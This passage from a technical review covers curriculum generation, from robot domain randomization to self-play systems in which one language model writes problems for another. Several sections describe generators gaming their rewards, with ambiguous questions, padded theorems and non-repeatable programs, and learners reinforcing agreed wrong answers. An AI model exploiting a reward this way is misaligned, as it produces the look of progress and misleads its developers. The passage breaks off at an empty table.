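2. Check that the robot now stays up for at least 85% of a full episode and follows its speed commands closely enough.
3. Run the new policy under the conditions of the last saved checkpoint. Its tracking error may be at most 5% worse than before, and its return at most 5% lower.
4. If both checks pass, save the policy and the wider range as the new checkpoint. If either fails, reload the old checkpoint and later try a range 40% of the way from the last success to the failure.

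If the robot has mastered pushes of strength 1 and fails at 3, for example, the next attempt is at 1.8. Without this rollback, or when trained on the hardest ranges from the start, the robot never learned to stay upright reliably. With it, the robot could later succeed on a range it had failed. One attempt to widen the motor range failed after about 4,500 iterations, but the robot eventually mastered a much wider range than that.

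The third step tests for forgetting that a success rate on the current distribution can hide. Bai and colleagues looked back at about 1,500 training phases to see whether the mastered range grew over the next three phases. It grew after 86% of the phases that passed both checks. It grew after only 56% of those where the robot passed the first check but had got worse under the earlier conditions, even though its episodes were slightly longer. It grew after 16% of those where the robot fell too early.

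More variety was not always better. A policy trained on four of the seven groups (motors, mass, pushes and centre of mass) succeeded in 36.8% of tests in which all seven were pushed to extremes together, compared with 28.1% for a policy trained on all seven. The researchers argue that the extra groups diluted the combinations from which the robot could still recover. However, they had chosen the four groups using the same kind of test. On six combinations that played no part in the choice, each policy won three, and the average difference was close to zero. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the smaller set outside the kind of extreme test used to select it.

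### Adding information about feasibility

All these methods judge environments by the learner's current results. Two methods from 2026 bring in further evidence.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu et al., 2026) uses the fact that, in a deterministic simulator, successes are reliable evidence about solvability and failures are not. The learner has to avoid unsafe states, such as a collision with the car in front on an icy road. A classifier predicts which environments are feasible. A share w of its training examples comes from a permanent store of environments that some earlier policy has solved, all labelled feasible. The rest are new episodes, labelled by their outcome.

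Suppose the learner once solved an environment but now always fails in it, and the environment is equally common in both sources. With w = 0.9, the ideal classifier predicts a 90% chance that it is feasible. An impossible environment never receives a positive label, so the classifier predicts zero. This difference lets the generator return to forgotten environments for rehearsal without confusing them with impossible ones. The generator also reserves some episodes for exploring environments that no policy has solved yet, but it still cannot distinguish the solvable ones from the impossible ones. On difficult starting conditions in simulated control tasks, So and colleagues achieved over 50% more coverage than the best existing method.

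Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, used knowledge of the domain. Their method, NOMAD-RL, trains a heating controller on simulated rooms with 25 parameters, such as insulation and heat-pump efficiency. The generator is a flow, as in GoFlow, but it learns from a set of scored examples. The program draws candidate rooms uniformly, improves each one with a few steps of local search, and scores it by

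U(z) = J(z) − λ₁ C(z) − λ₂ ln q(z)

Here C penalizes implausible physics and rooms that a simple fixed thermostat setting cannot keep comfortable. The last term rewards rooms that the generator rarely produces. Each candidate receives a Boltzmann weight, proportional to e^(U/τ), and the flow learns to reproduce the weighted set, with a penalty for large changes.

If the local search is left out of the calculation, the distribution on which this process settles is

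q(z) ∝ e^((J(z) − λ₁C(z)) / (τ + λ₂))

The bonus for rare rooms thus works like a higher entropy weight. Unlike an entropy weight, the cost C can reduce the share of the impossible environment without also reducing the share of the hard one. In the four-environment example with τ + λ₂ = 0.5, if only the impossible environment has a cost, with λ₁C = 1, its share falls from 9% to about 1%, while the share of the hard environment rises from 11% to 12%. The benefit depends on the cost being accurate. A room that a simple thermostat setting cannot control might still be manageable for a better controller, and the generator would then avoid a useful environment.

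The results measure the trade-off from broader training in one case, using a total cost that combines energy, discomfort and strain on the equipment. In the room for which a non-randomized controller had trained, NOMAD-RL's cost was 8.7% higher than that controller's. In a room with different physics, it was 51.4% lower. It was still 46.6% higher there than the cost of a conventional controller that planned with an exact model of the second room. These figures come from one preliminary training run with little tuning, so they are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

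## 2025–2026: language models that write their own problems

A generator can widen a range of masses or slopes by moving its two ends outward. Written problems have no such range, and often nobody has worked out the right answers. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore estimate a problem's difficulty from the learner's own answers and measure breadth by how similar the problems are to one another. Both measurements can be misleading in ways that don't apply to a physical parameter such as stump height.

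### R-Zero's two copies of one model

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with one pretrained language model and make two copies, a generator and a learner. People supply neither problems nor answers. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Freeze the learner and train the generator to write mathematics questions. The learner answers each question ten times, and the generator's reward depends on how far those answers agree.
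2. Let the generator write 8,000 new questions, and collect ten answers to each.
3. Treat the most common answer as the correct one. Keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. Freeze the generator and train the learner on the questions that remain. An answer earns 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise.

Both copies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every output earns the same reward.

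The generator's reward for a question is

1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

where p̂ is the share of the learner's answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 when half the answers match, 0.6 when three or seven of the ten do, and 0 when all ten do. Learnability also peaks at one half, but it depends on success, whereas p̂ measures only agreement. An ambiguous question with two readings may split the learner's answers evenly, and the generator then earns the full reward for a question that has no definite answer.

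A sound question can also get a wrong label. Suppose the learner finds the right answer three times in ten and gives the same wrong answer five times. The question passes the filter with that wrong answer as its label, and step 4 trains the learner to repeat it. *Absolute Zero* avoids wrong labels by running code to obtain the answer, which limits it to tasks that code can check.

A second term discourages repetition. The program compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences from machine translation, and groups similar ones into clusters. It then subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that cluster. If all the questions are rewordings of one template, and their BLEU scores are high enough to put them in one cluster, the penalty is 1 and no question earns a reward.

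With k equally common templates, the penalty is 1/k, so it shrinks quickly as the number of templates grows. The highest possible reward is 0.5 with two templates, 0.9 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. Going from ten templates to fifty raises that maximum by only 0.08, while a drop in agreement from 50% to 40% lowers the reward by 0.2. The reward therefore does little to push a generator with ten reliable templates toward using more.

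### Falling label accuracy and short-lived gains

Huang and colleagues tracked the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the largest model, they also took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and compared the majority-vote labels with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

| | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
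|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B score | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B score | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B score | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels (4B) | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |

Most of *R-Zero*'s improvement came in the first iteration, and every model later lost some of it. The project page reports a rise from 49.2 to 54.7 over three iterations for an 8B model. It also shows that training the generator helped at first. The 4B learner reached 48.1 after one iteration with a trained generator, but only 44.4 when an untrained one wrote the questions.

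The fall in label accuracy from 79% to 63% is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size, although GPT-4o will have made some mistakes of its own. Harder questions are one cause. The learner from the first iteration answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly but only 47% of the third's. A generator that makes its questions harder as the learner improves moves toward questions on which the learner's majority answer is less reliable.

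Removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the filter in step 3 lowered the mathematics score to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter discards questions on which the learner's answers vary widely, many of which are probably ambiguous or badly posed.

### Variants of the same problem

Wrong labels are one possible reason for the decline. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that another is growing repetition among the generated problems. When they ran R-Zero for five iterations, the 4B model's score fell to 42.9, almost exactly its starting score. Over the same period, the BLEU penalty fell, which suggests growing variety, but two other measures of repetition rose.

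They give two reasons for the discrepancy. BLEU compares wording, so it treats a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits as different from one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles, even though the same pair of equations solves both. The penalty also covers only the current batch, so the generator can reuse a template from an earlier iteration without being penalized.

To measure repetition across iterations, Li and colleagues retrieved the three most similar earlier questions for each new one and asked GPT-4o whether the new question duplicated any of them. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The definition of a duplicate was broad, covering any two questions that needed the same core method, and doubtful cases also counted. The pool of earlier questions also grows with each iteration, so new questions would have closer matches over time even if the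 generator never changed. Comparing R-Zero with Li and colleagues' own method is more informative, because the same bias applies to both, and their method's share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

R-Diverse changes the generator's penalty for repetition. A second language model translates each question into a short Python function that solves it, replacing names such as "apples" with x and y. An encoder turns the function into a list of numbers, and R-Diverse compares these lists instead of the questions' wording. It stores the lists from every iteration and reduces the generator's reward when a new question's list is too close to any stored list or to the stored lists as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the learner's training data.

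After five iterations, the 4B learner scored 52.6 and the 8B learner 56.5, without the decline seen under R-Zero. Removing the memory penalty lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, removing the code comparison by 2.1, and removing the old questions by 1.4. R-Diverse still labels questions by majority vote, so unless its labels also happened to be much better than R-Zero's, bad labels alone cannot explain R-Zero's decline.

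The late gains are less certain than they appear. The 4B model's average score rose by 1.9 points between the third and fifth iterations. More than half of that rise came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) exams, which have only 30 problems each, and the score on the 2025 exam had varied between 2 and 16 from one iteration to another.

The difficulty of the questions can seem appropriate throughout this process. The next table gives success rates on 200 questions from each iteration, judged against GPT-4o's answers. "Before" is the learner for which the generator wrote the questions, and "after" is the same learner once it has trained on those questions. The last column gives the untrained 4B model's success rate on R-Diverse's questions.

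| Iteration | R-Zero, before | R-Zero, after | R-Diverse, before | R-Diverse, after | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| 4 | – | – | 48.0% | 51.5% | 40.0% |
| 5 | – | – | 47.0% | 50.5% | 39.0% |

Both generators stay close to the 50% target, and R-Diverse's questions become harder for the untrained model. A researcher could not tell from the success rate alone which curriculum was repeating itself. This collapse differs from the one under the success reward, where the average score rises as the generator settles on easy environments.

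### Measures that missed the collapse

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also reran R-Zero for five iterations, changing only the learner's target from the majority vote to the answer the generator had written. They tracked the collapse with several measures and found that nearly all of it happened between the first and second iterations.

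Two of these, self-BLEU and the novelty rate, barely moved. Self-BLEU measures shared wording among the questions, and the novelty rate is the share of questions that differ by more than a fixed amount from every earlier one. Three others detected the change: the entropy of the generator's word choices, the *Vendi score* and *epiplexity*. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, so a thousand copies of one question score 1 and a thousand completely unrelated questions score 1,000. Epiplexity measures how much a fresh model can learn about the questions by training on them.

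The 8B generator's questions barely grew more diverse after the first iteration. Their Vendi score was 40.0 in that iteration and 42.2 when the researchers pooled the questions from all five, so the four later iterations added the equivalent of about two kinds of question.

In these runs, difficulty moved off target in a single iteration, as the learner's average success rate on the generated questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. This may not contradict the previous table. Huang and colleagues reported results only for questions that had passed the filter, and a filter that keeps only questions with middling agreement will hold the average near the middle regardless of what the generator produces. In the final iteration of the 8B run, only 6.4% of questions passed. The share of questions that pass is therefore a better warning sign than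 the average difficulty of those that do.

### What added variety costs

Dineen and colleagues propose *vocabulary dropout* as a remedy. Before each batch, the program randomly blocks the generator from using 15% or 25% of its tokens (words and word fragments), except for a few needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change every time, so the generator cannot settle on a fixed phrasing or on one fixed substitute for it. The simplest alternative, sampling the generator's words more randomly, failed because at a temperature of 1.5 or more the generator could no longer fill a batch with valid questions and answers.

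With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the pooled Vendi score rose from 42.2 to 57.2 for the 8B generator and from 52.1 to 70.2 for the 4B one. GPT-4.1-mini then classified the final iteration's questions as well-posed or ill-posed and solved each independently. The table covers the questions that passed the difficulty filter. Its last row gives the learner's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations.

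| | 4B, ordinary | 4B, dropout | 8B, ordinary | 8B, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions passing the filter | 946 | 1,222 | 510 | 1,408 |
| Ill-posed | 10% | 24% | 9% | 21% |
| Well-posed | 850 | 925 | 465 | 1,112 |
| With a correct answer | 275 | 269 | 163 | 325 |
| Learner's score | 38.3 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

In both models, blocking tokens more than doubled the share of ill-posed questions. The 8B generator produced enough additional sound questions to compensate, with twice as many correct answers as before, and its learner improved by 4.4 points. The 4B generator produced about three times as many ill-posed questions and no more correct ones, and its learner lost 1.8 points. Blocking 15% of the vocabulary instead raised the 4B learner's score by 1.0 point, to 39.3. A more capable generator thus seems able to add more variety before ill-posed questions cancel the benefit.

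The 8B gain calls for some caution because more than four fifths of it comes from three competition papers with 100 problems between them, and the ordinary loop had improved the 8B model by only 0.5 points over no training. A second experiment supports the gain, however. Dineen and colleagues took the dropout and ordinary questions, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the dropout questions scored 41.3 and the other scored 38.2, so the dropout questions were more useful even with the wrong answers removed.

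### Prism's map of mathematics

Blocking tokens makes the generator vary its output without telling it where to go. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives it a map. Mishra's method, Prism, takes about 12,500 problems from MATH, an existing set of competition problems, converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups the lists into 128 clusters. The clusters then stay fixed. Prism calculates the reward for each new question as follows:

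1. Assign the question to the nearest cluster, c.
2. Calculate a rarity bonus, e^(−n_c/n̄), where n_c is a running count of recent questions in that cluster and n̄ is the average count over all clusters.
3. Calculate a difficulty score from the learner's rate of agreement, p. The score is 1 − |p − 0.75|/0.4 when p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero outside that window.
4. Multiply the difficulty score by 1 + 5 × the rarity bonus.
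5. After each batch, shrink every count by 1% and add 0.01 for each new question in the cluster.

A question's difficulty score is multiplied by 6 if its cluster is unvisited, by about 2.8 if the cluster has an average count, and by about 1.25 if it has three times the average. A question with p = 0.5 in an unvisited cluster scores 0.375 × 6 = 2.25, while a question of ideal difficulty in a cluster with three times the average count scores only 1.25. Rarity does not raise the score of a question outside the difficulty window.

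This is closer to a wide prior than anything else in these systems, because the bonus pushes the generator toward using all 128 clusters equally. A cluster in which the learner never reaches 50% agreement earns no bonus, so the generator loses no reward by avoiding an impossible region, as it would under LSDR's penalty. The same rule also excludes clusters that are hard but solvable.

Mishra counted questions from the untrained model in 89 of the clusters, from R-Zero's generator in 65 and from Prism's in 107. R-Zero's generator put 951 questions into one cluster, almost all of them about when one polynomial divides another. The reported entropies are equivalent to about 31 equally used clusters for the untrained model, 13 for R-Zero and 56 for Prism.

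Starting from the same 4B model, Prism beat R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, including by 3.98 points on AMC (61.25 against 57.27), 3.68 on Minerva Math (56.62 against 52.94) and 1.42 on MATH-500. Mishra says the R-Zero results come from a re-implementation under identical conditions, but all seven match Huang and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places. Prism also ran for four iterations, while the published R-Zero scores come from three. The comparison may therefore be less even than it appears.

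Tests of Prism's individual parts on MATH-500 found small differences that could be due to chance. The rarity bonus alone raised the score from 79.60 to 80.46, or about four questions out of 500. Restarting the generator from the latest learner in each iteration lowered the score to 79.12 on its own but raised it to 81.02 with the bonus. Changing the bonus weight from 5 to 1 or 8 gave 78.32 and 78.80, both below R-Zero.

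Prism still depends on outside data, as Mishra acknowledges, because its map comes from problems that people wrote. A kind of problem missing from MATH has no cluster of its own, so the generator gets no extra reward for discovering it. A generator could also cover the clusters evenly while repeating one template inside each. Mishra measured breadth with the same clusters that Prism rewards, so the count of 107 shows that the reward worked as designed, but not that the questions are equally varied by an independent measure.

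### A judge of problem quality

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a learner to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks each proof, so wrong answers cannot enter the training data. The generator receives one of about 3,300 target theorems that the learner has not yet proved, and has to write a simpler, related one.

The reward is the product of two scores. The first is the fraction of the learner's eight attempts that fail, but it is zero if all eight fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The second comes from the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model, which rates how relevant the new theorem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated.

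Without the Guide, the generator began producing theorems that were difficult but lacked substance. Eventually, more than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The learner could prove many of these theorems, so it had more training data than before, but it proved fewer of the targets. With the Guide, the generated theorems stayed close to the targets in length and structure.

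Curves fitted to the results predict that the learner would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The researchers treat differences below 1.1 points as unreliable, so the Guide's benefit on this measure is real but modest. Giving the generator a target mattered more. Training with a generator that had neither a target nor a Guide worked no better than training on the target theorems alone, even though the generated theorems were suitably difficult. With the full method, a 7B model proved more targets than a 671B model of the same family did in four attempts at each.

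Some human judgement went into the Guide. Bailey and colleagues read generated theorems during a long trial run, noted their flaws and revised the Guide's instructions to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. Because the Guide is frozen, it cannot adapt if the generator finds a flaw nobody anticipated.

The learner can also collapse. With a different training algorithm, its proofs became nearly identical from one attempt to the next, so most theorems had a success rate of either 0 or 1. The generator received no reward for theorems at either rate, so it stopped learning.

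### The starting model as a wide prior

Language-model training often already includes a pull toward a fixed distribution. GRPO subtracts

β KL(π‖π_ref)

from the objective, where π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model, usually the one from which training started, and β is the penalty weight. If the reference model writes varied questions, this term might be expected to do the work of LSDR's wide prior.

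Li and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.01 for both generator and learner, as did Dineen and colleagues. Mishra lists 0.0001 for the learner and no value for the generator. A weight of 0.01 did not prevent collapse, since Dineen and colleagues used it in their ordinary runs, which still stagnated by the second iteration.

The order of the two distributions helps explain why. The model in training comes first, as in self-paced learning, so the penalty for dropping questions is limited. If the reference model came first, dropping any type of question entirely would make the penalty infinite. Suppose the generator keeps only one type of question, which made up 1% of the reference model's output, and leaves the relative proportions within that type unchanged. The divergence is ln 100, or 4.6, and at β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046. Even for a type that made up one question in a million,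 the penalty is 0.14. The difficulty reward in both studies goes up to 0.5, and GRPO magnifies differences in reward further by dividing by the standard deviation.

None of the ablations in these studies isolates the effect of β. The nearest test is KL-Cov, which Dineen and colleagues tried as an alternative to vocabulary dropout. It applies a much heavier KL penalty, with a weight of 1, to the 0.2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. With KL-Cov, the 8B learner's score rose from 39.4 to 41.6 and the 4B learner's fell from 38.3 to 37.0, while the length and vocabulary of the questions hardly changed.

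Bailey and colleagues froze the generator at its starting point, which amounts to an infinite weight. The frozen generator could not collapse, and the learner did better than it did with the target theorems alone. But the learner soon mastered the problems the frozen generator could write, and it finished behind the learner whose generator trained without a Guide.

The starting model is also a fairly narrow prior, with the equivalent of 31 equally used clusters on Mishra's map, compared with 56 for Prism. But most of its stated answers are correct, whereas the wide priors in the robot experiments contained many impossible environments. In the ordinary runs of Dineen and colleagues, the share of the generator's stated answers that were correct fell from 76% to 81% in the first iteration to about 38% in the fifth. Because the errors accumulated as the generator moved away from the starting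 model, a stronger pull back toward it might reduce wrong answers as well as repetition.

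## 2025–2026: filtering out tasks with no valid answer

A *data gate* stops individual bad problems from reaching the learner by controlling which generated tasks enter the training pool. A pull toward the starting model can make bad problems rarer, but it doesn't block any particular one.

Besides random programs and word problems with missing facts, other written tasks can also lack a valid answer. A Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order on each run, so it has no repeatable output to predict. "Tidy the kitchen" may be achievable, but a program cannot grade an attempt without knowing which final arrangements count as tidy. These tasks resemble a maze with a sealed-off goal, except that the learner can sometimes earn a reward by matching the answer the system happened to record.

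### Checking tasks by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues built a gate around code execution. Their generator writes Python functions with inputs, and the learner has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a function that fits a set of examples. A task enters the pool only if it passes three checks:

1. The function runs without an error and returns something.
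2. It uses no packages from a banned list.
3. It gives the same output on two separate runs.

The third check is cheap but imperfect. A function that returns one of two values with equal probability passes it half the time.

A task that passes all three checks enters the pool however badly the learner does on it, so the gate keeps valid tasks that the learner cannot yet solve. The success rate s affects only the generator's reward, which is 1 − s, or zero if the learner always or never succeeds. Taken literally, this pays most for the rarest successes, but a limited number of attempts shifts the best difficulty toward the middle. With eight attempts, a task earns on average

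1 − s − (1 − s)⁸

where s is now the true success rate. The average peaks at 0.65 when s is about 0.26. The four environments from the earlier example would earn 0.10, 0.50, 0.47 and 0, so the hard one is worth almost as much as the medium one. Under learnability it is worth about a third as much.

A 7B coding model trained this way improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The full method raised a general 7B model from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the learner, and prompting the same model for new tasks, still gave 45.4, so the generator's reward explains only about 1.4 points of the 7-point improvement. Removing earlier tasks from the generator's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8.

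### Training with and without the gate

Those tests all kept the gate. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues removed it. They trained a 4B model in both roles, with 16 answers to each problem, and varied the following:

- **The learner's reward.** An answer earns 1 if it matches the true output from running the code. In the alternative version, it earns the share of the 16 answers that agree with it.
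- **The generator's reward.** This is 1 minus the learner's success rate, judged against either the true output or the output that the generator itself claimed.
- **The gate.** When on, it requires a program to run and to give the same output twice. When off, it admits any response that the system can parse.

The experiments used the Python output-prediction task and a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. In this language, MAX(x, ADD(y, 2)) gives 6 when x is 3 and y is 4. Every accepted expression has exactly one integer result, and the model had not seen the language in its earlier training. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved after training.

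| Generator judged by | Learner judged by | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Starting model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

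The model learned Python well with the gate on, even when neither reward used the true output. Without the gate, it lost almost all of its original ability, whichever rewards were used.

The agreement reward can reinforce wrong answers because it scores each answer by the fraction of the 16 answers that match it. If ten are "cat" and six are "dog", "cat" gets 0.625 and "dog" gets 0.375, so training makes "cat" more common whether or not it is right. Once all 16 answers match, every one gets 1 and learning stops. In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap between the learner's reward and its true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. With the gate on and the generator judged by its own claims, the gap stayed near zero, presumably because the most common answer to a well-defined program is usually correct.

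Training failed differently when the learner's reward depended on the true output. The generator wrote programs whose output depended on the order of items in a set, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. The recorded output was partly arbitrary, so the reward carried little information. This explains why the learner stopped improving, but it is less clear why accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01.

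When the learner was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, accuracy in Python collapsed in fewer steps if the generator was judged by true outputs than if it was judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a generator judged by true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the learner's answers converge quickly.

Another possible explanation is the reward structure. The generator earns most when the learner's answers are wrong, and the learner earns most when its answers agree, so both do best when the learner is unanimously wrong. That incentive is not enough to cause collapse, since the same two rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67 with the gate on. The effect also concerns speed in Python, while the final scores in the small language show the opposite pattern, with 0.38 for the generator judged by truth and 0.18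 for the other.

### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The Python results support this, since the choice of rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.04 with the gate on, while removing the gate lowered it by at least 0.66.

In the small language, by contrast, whether training collapsed without a gate depended on the reward. The learner stayed near its starting level when rewarded for correct answers, but fell well below it when rewarded for agreement. Each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 0.04, so the ungated score of 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated scores of 0.60 to 0.63.

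Pu and colleagues explain that the language serves as the gate because it cannot produce an ambiguous result. An expression that divides by zero has no result, so every answer to it presumably earns zero, which wastes training time and teaches the learner nothing. With an ambiguous Python program, one answer can earn more reward than another for no good reason, which can mislead the learner.

The generator's reward is another reason for caution. The printed formula is 1 − s with no exception at zero, so this failure reward is highest for tasks that nobody solves and favours impossible environments. All four ungated runs used it, so they do not show how training would go with *Absolute Zero*'s reward, which is zero when every attempt fails. Pu and colleagues also mention a difficulty window that does not appear in their formulas, so their code may have differed from the printed version.

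Changing the reward would probably not remove the need for a gate in Python. If a program prints two words in random order, a learner that guesses the order will match the recorded output about half the time. *Absolute Zero*'s reward for that program is about 0.5, the same as for a sound problem of medium difficulty. Learnability has the same problem with the two T-shaped mazes that look identical.

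### Letting some failed tasks through

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by admitting each failed program with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They used the agreement reward for the learner and judged the generator by its own claims. Raising the leak rate from 0 to 5% increased the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

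The collapse did not show on a broader, mixed set of test problems at a leak rate of 40%, where the score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The score fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%.

The share of training tasks that are invalid depends on both the leak rate and the proportion of proposals that fail the check. At a leak rate of 5%, leaked tasks make up about 5% of admitted tasks if half of all proposals fail, but 31% if nine in ten fail. Part of the increase in the gap may also be automatic, because agreement on a task with no correct answer counts entirely toward the gap. If the learner always agreed on leaked tasks and otherwise stayed the same, leaked tasks would have to make up a third of the training data to explain the whole increase.

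In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 5%. Accuracy kept up with the strictly gated run until step 400, but was 0.420 against that run's 0.674 by step 450 and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start. Invalid tasks may be more damaging late in training, or results may vary a lot between runs.

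Even with a strict gate, the curriculum did not keep growing, and late in training fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the pool. The run that used ground-truth judgments throughout learned quickly from new problems until about step 160, more slowly from old ones until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Letting some failed programs through the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks or changing the curriculum instead. Coverage bonuses are one way to change the curriculum, provided that the extra tasks are valid.

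### Requiring at least one success

A task can pass a formal check even if it is badly worded. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on planning problems, such as allocating slots at a hackathon, in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. The generator writes a story, a mathematical formulation and code to solve the problem. An optimisation program solves the formulation, and a filter rejects the task if no plan satisfies the constraints or if the objective can improve without limit. The learner sees only the story, so if the story omits a constraint, the recorded answer may be wrong for the problem as described. The optimisation program cannot detect this.

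A second filter gives the learner eight attempts at each problem and discards those it solves every time or never. Over 15 rounds of training, the learner failed every attempt at 55.7% of the problems that had passed the first filter, so these were discarded even though their formulations had a definite best answer. The learner succeeded one to six times on 32.3% and seven or eight times on 12.0%.

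Some of those problems probably had faulty stories, and others were merely hard. As calculated earlier, a learner that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. The filter can also keep invalid problems. If a problem has two equally plausible answers and the learner picks between them at random, the problem passes 99% of the time. A success filter is good at removing tasks that teach nothing now, but it cannot replace a check on validity.

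The method raised an 8B model's average over six benchmarks from 56.2 to 81.6. The generator's reward depended on the problem's structure, such as how many constraints shared variables, and used targets based on problems of medium difficulty. A version that instead rewarded the generator based on success rates averaged 69.8. However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm for that version, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

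In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) put a similar rule into the reward. Their generator writes a request, a list of software tools and the correct call to one or more of them. Formal checks confirm that each tool called is on the list and that the values in the call appear in the request. The difficulty reward is 1 if the learner succeeds in 25% to 75% of eight attempts and falls smoothly outside that band. It is zero if every attempt fails, because such tasks are likely to be ambiguous or unsolvable.

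Under this formula, a task solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.58. Without the special rule, a task never solved would get 0.11, the same as one solved all eight times, so the rule changes the reward only slightly. The smooth slope matters more. The full method raised a 1.5B model's average from 24.85 to 47.84. Removing the difficulty reward lowered the average by 4.30 points, and replacing the slope with hard cut-offs lowered it by almost as much, 3.74 points. With hard cut-offs, a generator whose task falls just outside the range gets no sign that it was close.

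For tasks without a single correct answer, such as summaries, *SCOPE* (2026) uses a judge model to write three to five grading criteria. The learner makes four attempts, and the program discards tasks whose average grade falls outside 0.2 to 0.8. A vague task can still receive middling grades, so this filter mainly measures difficulty. CoT-Self-Instruct, by Yang and colleagues, filters checkable tasks by whether answers agree and uncheckable ones with a model trained to predict preferences.

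Some systems keep problems that the learner has never solved. Bailey and colleagues had a separate language model label each of their target theorems solvable, unsolvable or unknown, and removed only those labelled unsolvable. This can keep theorems that are far too hard for the learner to prove, but it depends on the accuracy of the other model's labels.

*GASP* (2026) selects 146 real coding problems, almost 25% of its training set, because a 7B model never solved them in 100 attempts, even after several rounds of reinforcement learning. These problems guide the generator toward tasks that might help the learner solve them. Keeping unsolved problems is safer when they come from a human-written coding benchmark than from the generator, because benchmark problems are much more likely to have valid solutions.

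### Reaching the goal first

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) requires the generator, instead of the learner, to complete each task successfully. It trains models to act in a simulated household, a science laboratory and a set of phone-style apps. The generator explores, declares a goal and carries it out. The program saves the resulting state, resets the environment and gives the learner only a written description of the task. The learner succeeds if it produces the same relevant changes.

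The demonstration proves that the goal is reachable, as in asymmetric self-play, where Alice performs each task before Bob attempts it. The demonstration also provides a check for goals that would otherwise have none. However, the written description can still omit necessary details. If the generator puts a mug in one cupboard and then describes the task as "put the mug away", a learner that chooses another cupboard may fail. The filter requires every object or app named in the description to appear in the demonstration, but this does not ensure that the description is complete.

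The generator can also save intermediate states as subtasks. A failed attempt then earns a reward equal to the share of subtasks it completed, such as 0.5 for two of four. If failed attempts complete different numbers of subtasks, the learner gets a useful signal before its first full success. Near the end of training in the app environment, 22% of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without subtasks.

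| Version | Household | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
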